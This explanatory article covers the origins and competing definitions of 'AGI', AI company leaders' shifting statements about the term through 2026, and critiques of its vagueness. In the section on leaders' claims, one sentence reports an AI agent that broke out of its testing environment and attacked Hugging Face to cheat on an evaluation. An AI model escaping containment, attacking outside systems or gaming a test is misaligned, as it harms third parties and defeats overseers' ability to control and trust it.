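# Calls to abandon the term "AGI"

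## What AGI was coined to mean and how the definitions multiplied

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be, which humans to compare against and what sort of tasks count. The term first appeared in a 1997 paper about nanotechnology and war. A small group of researchers came up with it again in the early 2000s, and it later became the declared goal of some of the largest AI companies. Goldman's *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (2025) reports that company leaders have since turned against the word. Many researchers also want to abandon it. The term is still in use, however. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026).

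### Narrow and general AI

The word "general" contrasts AGI with narrow AI, meaning a system that handles one kind of problem. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The AI developer Peter Voss pointed out in a 2024 interview with InTechnology, an Intel podcast, that Deep Blue could not even play checkers. He thinks the intelligence in such a project belongs to the engineers, who work out how to turn a particular problem into something a computer can work through.

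*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why skill at chess is good evidence of general ability in a person but not in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a human grandmaster must have learned it with an ability that could have been used to learn many other things. A chess program's skill comes from the intelligence of its programmers, so it tells us nothing about what the program could do besides play chess.

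When John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, he meant machines that think, learn and reason as people do, according to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023). This turned out to be much harder than he expected, and over the following decades researchers settled for solving one type of problem at a time. By the late 1990s, some of them were frustrated with this approach. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term "artificial general intelligence" as an attempt to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that divided her colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. She adds that some of the projects seen as limited, such as game-playing, later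 helped the whole field advance.

### Who coined it

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a nanotechnology conference in November 1997. Gubrud was writing about arms races. He feared that self-replicating molecular factories, or an arms industry that ran without people, would let a state build up its forces so quickly that its rivals would feel pressure to move first. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI that could match or beat the human brain "in complexity and speed", pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Such machines did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs such as planning a battle,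 flying an aircraft or running a mine.

Hardly anyone in AI noticed. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew the title would annoy people because, as he says in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with "artificial general intelligence".

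In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel says he had reservations about all three words in "artificial general intelligence" but thought the alternatives were worse. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for much the same idea. That term implied that everyone else's AI was weak, although Deep Blue, as Goertzel notes, was strong at chess. Philosophers also already used it when discussing whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" kept the familiar letters "AI" and echoed the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

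The participants do not quite agree on who deserves credit for the term. Voss and Jovanović credit Goertzel, Legg and Voss jointly, in 2002. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, credits Legg alone, in 2001. Goertzel also names only Legg. The book's definition was more demanding than Gubrud's. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, an AGI should have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solve complex problems of many kinds, and learn to solve problems that it knew nothing about when it was created.

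OpenAI gave the term its best-known definition in April 2018. The company's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and says OpenAI's mission is to ensure that such systems benefit all of humanity. This definition is closer to Gubrud's than to the one in Goertzel's book, because it is based on what work a machine can take over and leaves out self-understanding and learning.

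### Six definitions side by side

By 2023 there were enough definitions that researchers at Google DeepMind reviewed nine of them before writing their own, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. Their framework, Levels of AGI, grades systems instead of setting a single threshold. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The level below these, "Emerging", is for systems about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and the framework placed the chatbots of 2023 there. A separate scale distinguishes narrow systems from general ones, with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, classed as a narrow Virtuoso.

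Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, set a stricter test at Davos in 2025. He defined AGI as a system that "exhibits all the cognitive capabilities that humans have", because he thought nothing less would show the system to be truly general (transcript in DebateUS's *What is Artificial General Intelligence?*). Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind use nearly the same words and try to make them measurable. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would compare a system on each one with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.

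François Chollet, then at Google, defined intelligence rather than AGI, but his definition has become one of the main competing definitions of AGI. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much practice it has had. Skill alone is a misleading measure, he argues, because developers with unlimited training data can "buy" any level of skill on a given task without making the system better at the next one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the third in a series of tests that grew out of his paper, measures this efficiency by counting the moves a system takes to solve an environment it has never seen. To beat the test, the system must use its moves at least as efficiently as people do, averaged over a private set of environments.

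| Definition | How much it must do | Physical work | Compared with whom | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Essentially any phase of industry or war | Partly: flying aircraft, running mines | "The human brain" | Replacing people |
| Voss, early 2000s, quoted by Goldman | Any cognitive task | Not required | A competent person | Learning to do the task reliably |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Not excluded | "Humans" | Performance, with autonomy |
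| Chollet, 2019 | Tasks the system was not prepared for | Not at issue | Humans with similar starting knowledge | Efficiency of learning |
| Google DeepMind's levels, 2023 | Most tasks | Not required | Percentiles of skilled adults | Performance, including at learning |
| Hassabis, 2025 | All human cognitive capabilities | Not mentioned | Humans in general | Having every capability |

Whether a definition requires "most" or "all" can change which systems qualify. A system that did nine-tenths of the world's paid work but could not form lasting memories would satisfy OpenAI's charter but fail Hassabis's test. Burnell and colleagues argue that such gaps matter in practice because a serious weakness in even one of their ten faculties would probably leave a system unable to do some things that most people can.

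Physical ability gradually dropped out of the definitions. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, expected a machine that could grease a car as well as read Shakespeare. In a later test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Voss has a more principled argument for leaving out the body, which he calls the "Helen Hawking" theory. Helen Keller had very limited senses and Stephen Hawking very limited movement, and both were plainly intelligent. OpenAI's charter does not specify whether AGI must have physical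 abilities, although much economically valuable work is manual.

The definitions also differ on which human an AI must match. Goldman notes that Voss's version, "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can", leaves open who counts as competent. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) picks a well-educated adult and adapts psychologists' tests of human ability to check for a match. A much stricter definition, one of the samples collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires an AI to be better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Even under the modest definitions, a machine that matched a competent practitioner in every field would surpass any single person, because no one is a competent lawyer, chemist and translator of Finnish poetry.

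The split between performance and learning is older than the term "AGI". Chollet traces it to two early views of AI. Minsky defined AI in 1968 as getting machines to do tasks that would require intelligence in a person, whereas McCarthy's view, as a later survey paraphrased it, was about tasks that the machine had never seen and that nobody had prepared it for. A system can meet one definition and fail the other, which is one of several ways the definitions now conflict in practice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system can outdo an educated adult on tasks that reward knowledge and still score near the bottom on novel puzzles like Chollet's.

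### Superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in most or all respects. It differs from AGI in its level of ability, which is separate from breadth. Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but extremely narrow, and the first large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), which were general but could barely form a sentence.

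The people who popularised "AGI" expected it to lead to superintelligence because they saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. Gubrud had gone further in 1997, arguing that a machine with human intelligence would not get tired, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling, so "merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability". If he was right, the gap between AGI and superintelligence may be small in practice, though the concepts remain distinct.

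In everyday use, people now often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says many people who now talk about AGI mean superintelligence or something else, such as consciousness. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the US Marine Corps University, treats the two terms as synonyms and defines both as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains.

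### Jagged capabilities

All of these definitions are harder to apply because AI systems improve unevenly. A system has jagged capabilities when it is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. The observation goes back at least to 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers managed high-level reasoning with relatively little computation but struggled with basic perception. The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. As *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) summarises the results, AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

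People's abilities are uneven too, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures jaggedness against the human pattern. For each task, it subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation, which gives the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. It caps extreme values, at three in its example, so that one enormous strength does not dominate the result. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these numbers across tasks. A model that beats humans by the same margin on every task, or loses by the same margin on every task, scores zero.

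Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two of Google's own models, both since overtaken by newer ones. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24, or 1.99 standard deviations above the people who sit the exam. On ARC-AGI-1, the first of the puzzle tests based on Chollet's work, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, or 1.02 standard deviations below. This put it in roughly the top 3% of a talented group at mathematics and the bottom 16% of people at visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human averages, and the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. The newer model was better at both tasks, but it improved most at visual puzzles, where the older model had been weak. Two tasks are far too few to characterise either model, and the figures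 are meant only to show how the method works.

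## What lab leaders have said about the term since 2024

AI companies used to advertise their belief in AGI. Goldman recalls in Fortune that OpenAI's head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas" and that Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, led researchers in campfire chants of "Feel the AGI!" Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, claimed in a paper to see "sparks of AGI" in GPT-4. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build AGI, which he said might come as soon as 2025 or 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was committed to "building full general intelligence".

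Starting in late 2024, several company leaders played down the term, and in 2026 some of them began using it again. They have made three different claims: that "AGI" is a useless word, that we have already passed AGI, and that AGI is a long way off. All three sound like reasons to stop talking about AGI, but the last two make sense only if the word means something fairly definite. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made the first two, at least once in the same interview.

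### Altman talks the word down

At a symposium in November 2024, Altman said OpenAI now tried to talk about levels of progress. He said the yes-or-no question of whether a system was AGI "became too coarse as we get closer". The answer is clearly no when systems are far from AGI, but as they get closer it depends on where AGI is taken to begin. The remark appears in Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI...*, a repost of a CNBC report from August 2025.

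A month later, at the New York Times DealBook Summit, Altman gave a different reason for caring less about AGI. He guessed that it would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less", the journalist Alex Heath reported for The Verge. Altman expected the world to carry on in mostly the same way, with faster growth, and thought many of the dangers people associate with AGI would come later, during a long continuation from AGI to superintelligence. Heath contrasted this with OpenAI's claim less than two years earlier that AGI could "elevate humanity". Altman still treated AGI as a real event that would happen at a particular time, but doubted that it would be the important one.

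Altman sounded more confident in January 2025, when he wrote on his blog, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI," adding "as we have traditionally understood it". Futurism pointed out that this left the meaning of AGI unclear, since OpenAI had defined it by economically valuable work while Altman had also called it a "magic intelligence in the sky". Rumours spread that OpenAI had already built AGI in secret. According to Fortune (2025), a post by the AI writer Gwern Branwen contributed to the rumours by arguing that OpenAI's new reasoning models could produce the data needed to train better ones. Altman told fans to lower their expectations and dismissed talk of deploying AGI the next month as "Twitter hype". This was consistent with his blog post, since a company can know how to build something without having built it, but he was already having to manage how people interpreted the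 term.

Sam Altman's best-known remark against the term came in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. The model had disappointed some people. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, called it "incremental, not revolutionary". Asked on CNBC's *Squawk Box* whether GPT-5 brought the world any closer to AGI, Altman replied, "I think it's not a super useful term." According to Newsio, he said that different companies and people used different definitions. He also criticized one definition, an AI that can do "a significant amount of the work in the world", because the nature of work keeps changing. As machines take over some tasks, people move on to others, which changes what an AI would have to do to meet the definition.

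The second fault looks repairable, because a definition could name the jobs that people did in a particular year. The first is harder to repair, because a company can't make anyone else adopt its definition. Altman had his own definition, which GPT-5 did not meet because the model could not keep learning by itself. He could have answered the question with a plain no, but he said the whole issue "doesn't really matter", because people would rely on steadily improving models for more and more things.

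In October 2025, Sam Altman treated "AGI" as interchangeable with other terms. Asked in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* what united OpenAI's many recent deals, he said the company was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence". On a livestream later that month, he gave OpenAI a different target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as wanting to "define what that means rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

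By December he was suggesting that AGI might already be in the past. On the Big Technology Podcast's *Sam Altman* (2025), he proposed that everyone agree that "AGI kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world very much so far, and turn to defining superintelligence. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* notes that he had predicted in 2024 that AGI would whoosh by with surprisingly little effect on society. He called the present a "fuzzy period" in which a growing number of people thought AGI had been reached. He also said "we never defined that", although OpenAI's charter has contained a definition since 2018. He may have meant that no definition ever won general agreement. He was proposing a way to end the argument, and he offered no evidence that any particular test had been met.

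### Disliking the word while expecting the technology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has rejected the term without seeming to lower expectations for AI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he told CNBC that AGI was a "marketing term" and that he preferred to talk about a "country of geniuses in a data center". In a separate interview there with the Wall Street Journal, he predicted AI that was better than almost all humans at almost everything. He did not know whether it would come by 2027 but did not expect it to take "a whole bunch longer". After that, he said, AI would surpass all humans at everything, "even robotics". Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"* describes both interviews.

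The technology Amodei predicted would be more capable than most definitions of AGI require, including the one in OpenAI's charter. So his objection to the term doesn't indicate how soon he expects the technology or how powerful he expects it to be. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called the term "outdated" in January 2026, a slightly milder criticism because it implies the term was once useful.

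### The word comes back

In early 2026 Altman told Forbes that at OpenAI "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it." A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that getting to AGI would take many "medium-sized breakthroughs" but probably no big one. Both statements appear in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a copy of a post from The Verge. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, disagreed with the original claim. "I don't think we are anywhere close," he said, according to AivoraAI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*, a compilation some way removed from the original interview. If the quotation is right, it is one of the few flat denials from the head of a large AI company, and it implies that Nadella has some idea of what AGI would be.

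OpenAI's leaders made bolder claims over the spring and summer. In Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman was asked about the long debate over how far models trained on text could go. "It is going to go to AGI," he answered. In July Altman went beyond AGI, saying on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The term refers to the point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee what follows. Fortune (2026) connected the remark with an incident the week before, when an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

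On 26 August TIME published Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026), for which Altman gave extensive interviews. Altman expected that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. This forecast is more precise than most of his earlier statements because it has a date. But nobody outside the company could check whether he had been right, because the system need not be released and Altman would decide whether it counted.

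On the same day, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was asked about the race to AGI on an earnings call. He replied that there was little point in arguing about it because the industry had not even agreed on what intelligence was. He then said that AGI had already been achieved for many tasks, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). As evidence, he cited a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system works out unfamiliar environments.

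Nvidia had used an unmodified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scores about 30% without help. It had added a memory that persists when the model runs out of room for text, and a supervisor program that redirects the model when it keeps repeating itself without making progress. François Chollet, who created the test, objected that a perfect score on the public demonstration environments is not a perfect score on the benchmark. The phrase "AGI for many tasks" is also odd, because "general" was meant to exclude systems that are good at only some things.

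In his next interview, released on 1 September on Heath's Sources podcast, Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Yet he also thought it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that many people would look at current models and say so. Asked what it would mean for a company to declare AGI, he said, "I don't think it matters." He said people at OpenAI were much more likely to talk about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". These quotations come from Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that on 2 September, at a G20 summit on innovation, he praised the forthcoming Astra model's ability to invent new things as "a very AGI-like thing".

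### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. In more guarded remarks, he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that in a couple of years people might look back on roughly that time, and perhaps Astra, as the moment when AGI was created.

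He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Frederic Lardinois covered the briefing for The New Stack, and Siegler quotes his report in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said AGI was no longer a contractual trigger, because OpenAI and Microsoft had rewritten their agreement in April, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Altman had used "spiritual" in the same way after the Forbes interview. In both cases, the word let OpenAI be associated with having built AGI without having to show that it had.

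The main reason Brockman gave was computer use, meaning that Astra can work a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said this mattered because people who wanted an AI to use a piece of software had usually needed to write a special connector for it, and a lot of software offered no way to do so. A model that can use the ordinary screen is "almost this universal connector". He said OpenAI had had this idea in 2015, before the company had properly started. The argument has some force because so much paid work happens on computers, but it shows only that Astra can attempt a very wide range of tasks, not how many of them it does well.

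His other evidence was ARC-AGI-3, which he declared "saturated". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% with an elaborate set of supporting tools and 66% with the standard set. OpenAI's previous best model had scored 7.8%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called this meaningful progress but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test covers one part of intelligence, and that he was confident people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not.

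A year before Brockman's interview with Stratechery, Altman had said GPT-5 fell short of AGI because it could not keep learning. The interviewer asked Brockman whether AGI would need a model that really learns as it goes, since current models get by through writing things down. Brockman considered this an engineering detail. He wanted a system "that can learn from you, that can adapt to what your needs are", and notes in a scratchpad had turned out to work far better than anyone had expected. This is a defensible view, since people rely on notes too. But it means that OpenAI's leaders no longer treated the gap Altman had identified as an obstacle, partly because the technology had improved and partly because Brockman was asking for something less specific.

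Huang wrote on social media the Monday after the launch that "AGI has arrived." Twelve days earlier, he had told investors that nobody had agreed on what intelligence was.

Altman went back to saying that AGI has no clear starting point. At a Semafor event in November 2026, an interviewer asked him whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI and the process repeats. He compared the question to the one about AGI and said that nobody could draw a clear line between not having either one and having it. A clip of this answer then spread online as Altman's announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026). In the rest of the answer, he said that OpenAI was using its AI to speed up work on the next models but was definitely not letting AI design its successors without human supervision. His latest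 description of those models doesn't compare them to humans. He expects them to be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

### Leaders who kept the word

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, has not abandoned the term. He defined AGI strictly, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, at the same Davos meeting where Amodei dismissed the term. Goldman notes that Hassabis has told reporters the world is "on the cusp" of AGI, and Windows Central reports that he worries society is not ready for it. A definition as demanding as his keeps the term useful for longer, because a single thing that most people can do and a system can't is enough to show that AGI has not arrived. Walsh expected to find such a counterexample in Astra.

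Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said in January 2025 that AGI was coming very soon. He was speaking at the launch of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion project to build data centres.

### Useless, passed or far off

| Date | Speaker and setting | What they said | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Altman, FinRegLab symposium | "too coarse as we get closer" | Levels are better than yes or no |
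| December 2024 | Altman, DealBook Summit | "matter much less" | Coming soon, but no turning point |
| January 2025 | Altman, blog | "we know how to build AGI" | Within reach |
| January 2025 | Dario Amodei, CNBC at Davos | "marketing term" | Bad word for something that is coming |
| January 2025 | Hassabis, Davos | "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have" | Good word, strictly defined |
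| August 2025 | Altman, CNBC | "not a super useful term" | Too many definitions |
| December 2025 | Altman, Big Technology Podcast | "kinda went whooshing by" | Passed |
| January 2026 | Daniela Amodei | "outdated" | No longer useful |
| Early 2026 | Altman, Forbes | "basically have built AGI" | Nearly or already here, then withdrawn |
| Early 2026 | Nadella, replying to Altman | "I don't think we are anywhere close" | Far off |
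| 26 August 2026 | Altman, TIME | An internal system he would call AGI by year's end | Months away |
| 26 August 2026 | Huang, earnings call | Achieved for many tasks | Partly here, though undefined |
| 1 September 2026 | Altman, Sources podcast | "irrelevant marketing term" | Useless, and "sort of" here |
| 3 September 2026 | Brockman, Astra briefing | "Welcome to the AGI era" | Here, in a "fuzzy" sense |
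| 7 September 2026 | Huang, social media | "AGI has arrived" | Here |
| November 2026 | Altman, Semafor event | No clear line separates before from after | Cannot be dated |

Altman's position on the Sources podcast, that AGI is too poorly defined to be worth discussing but is "sort of" here, can be read consistently, though it looks contradictory. Current models meet some people's definitions and not others', and he sees no point in asking whose definition is right because no further fact about the models would settle it. On that reading, "AGI has whooshed by" is true under the lenient definitions and false under the strict ones. Huang's unqualified "AGI has arrived" can't be read this way because he does not say which definition he has in mind.

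Brockman's version is closer to testable. He told Stratechery that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". A survey could check this if it asked people to state their thresholds in advance. The definition in OpenAI's own charter would be the natural test for the company, which can measure how well its models do economically valuable work. But it left those results out of the launch materials, as Tech Trenches observed. Brockman's evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning than to the charter's definition.

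Very few of these leaders have said that AGI is far off. Nadella did, and Altman briefly pulled back, saying that more breakthroughs were needed. The leaders' move away from the word in 2025 therefore doesn't indicate a loss of confidence in the technology. Amodei, for example, called AGI a marketing term in the same week that he predicted AI better than almost everyone at almost everything. But the move came straight after GPT-5's lukewarm reception, which encouraged people to see it as a loss of confidence and raised questions about the companies' motives.

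OpenAI's leaders have been most consistent in claiming that AGI will not arrive at a single moment. Altman said something like this in 2024, 2025 and 2026, both when he was playing down the term and when he was close to claiming success. Brockman changed his mind. He had expected "this point in time that everyone agrees that is the AGI", but says it "hasn't played out like that at all". A better definition would not entirely settle when AGI arrives. Even if everyone accepted Google DeepMind's list of ten cognitive faculties, a system with uneven capabilities could pass the human average in mathematical reasoning years before it did so in perception or memory. People would still have to decide whether to date AGI from when the system passed the first of those averages, the last or some point in between.

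## The argument that the term is too vague

Altman complained in 2025 that everyone uses a different definition of AGI. This was already true twenty years earlier, but few people minded then. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2026 essay that the term was useful when the technology was far away but misleads people now that the technology is close.

### The fuzzy cloud

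Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud", meaning a spread of related ideas with no exact centre. She doesn't consider this a fault in itself, since "love" and "justice" are fuzzy too. A fuzzy word works as long as it points the listener in roughly the right direction. In the early 2000s, when an AI system might recognise zip codes or filter spam and do nothing else, "artificial general intelligence" did this well. Listeners understood that it meant something far more capable than a spam filter, whether the speaker had in mind matching people or beating them, at all tasks or only most.

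The differences might have stayed unimportant if AI had improved evenly. An AI that went from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human would have met all the definitions at about the same time. But capabilities turned out to be jagged, with AI much better at some things than others, so it could meet one definition long before the next. Toner thinks today's best systems already meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. She imagines three people who can talk about "AGI" for a long time without noticing that they disagree about what it is. One means o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with access to tools. Another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means an AI that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included.

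The vagueness of "AGI" matters more as AGI gets closer. Suppose, for illustration, that AI meets the various definitions one after another between 2025 and 2035. Someone who asked in 1995 when to expect AGI would have been told "in 30 to 40 years" and had little reason to ask which definition the forecaster was using. Someone who asks in 2026 would be told anything from "last year" to "in nine years", depending only on the definition.

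Toner thinks the common reply that we will know AGI when we see it has plainly failed, because serious people announced AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 while others still put it a decade or more away. By contrast, Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, argues that the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows AGI has not arrived, because the dispute would have ended if AI had crossed the threshold. That follows only if everyone would recognise AGI, which jagged capabilities make unlikely.

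Toner would have retired "AGI" in 2022, because ChatGPT was already general in a way that no earlier AI had been. She is content to keep "superintelligence" for now. She considers it just as fuzzy, but thinks it still describes something different enough from current AI to indicate where AI is heading. By her reasoning, that term will also stop being useful if AI keeps improving.

### Impact, internals and behaviour

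Toner complains that definitions of AGI have diverged. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think each kind of definition fails even when considered alone. In a 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they sort definitions by whether they refer to an AI system's impact on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in controlled tests.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by impact, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor are also mainly interested in impact, and they agree that such a system would matter enormously. But they call it a "category error" to test for impact in a laboratory, because impact depends on the world at least as much as on the system. Medical researchers, for example, run experiments on people. Society won't let an AI do that on a large scale by itself, so no AI can do the whole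 job, however capable it is. They also doubt that anyone could simulate most jobs realistically enough, so nobody will know whether AI can do them until firms have tried. Under an impact definition, people can therefore identify AGI only after it has arrived.

Other researchers want to know whether a system is humanlike on the inside, for example whether it understands cause and effect and learns skills as people do. Nobody can observe this directly, so they test behaviour instead. A machine passes the Turing test, the best-known example, if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. Developers keep building systems that pass such tests without the humanlike internals that researchers hoped to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform society long before it is humanlike in every respect, so systems would meet a definition of this kind too late for their purposes.

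Most definitions refer to behaviour, usually scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Once a benchmark defines success, developers work to beat it, and a high score becomes weaker evidence that the system is useful for other tasks. Chollet made a similar complaint about skill that developers "buy" with training data.

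Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all of this happens because people care about AGI for its expected effects on the world but try to define it by properties of the system, which are only loosely linked to those effects. If they are right, the term would have a problem even if everyone agreed on a definition.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about impact is convincing for medicine, where law and ethics limit what an AI may do. It is less convincing for translation or programming, where a client can give the same job to a person and an AI and compare the results. Their objection to internal definitions mostly reflects what they want to know, since someone who wonders whether an AI is conscious will still care about its internals.

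### GPT-6 Astra under different definitions

A week after OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, the AGI Society, which links to the field's own conference and journal, compared the model against tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Greg Brockman nor Jensen Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. For some of the oldest tests, including the Turing test, it cites evidence from earlier GPT models.

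The Society also warns against crediting Astra with everything OpenAI has achieved. Within days of the launch, OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it.

The best evidence for Astra is its score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system works out unfamiliar games. Harvey (2026) reported in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that leading models had scored under 1% in March. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, slightly below the 66% in press coverage of the launch, and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The standard setup gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes.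 The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so this efficiency is a substantial part of what it is looking for. It still doesn't call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of real life, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve them with the standard setup. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was harsher about the first version of the test. "There's nothing about ARC that's general," he said in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*.

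Even "efficiently" has more than one meaning here. ARC Prize counts moves, but efficiency could also be measured by cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of energy in a 90-minute session of around nine games.

Astra fares less well under the charter's definition. OpenAI reported that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These are success rates on particular sets of tasks, and they don't show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work. The day after the launch, Bauschard (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* and called Astra "proto-AGI".

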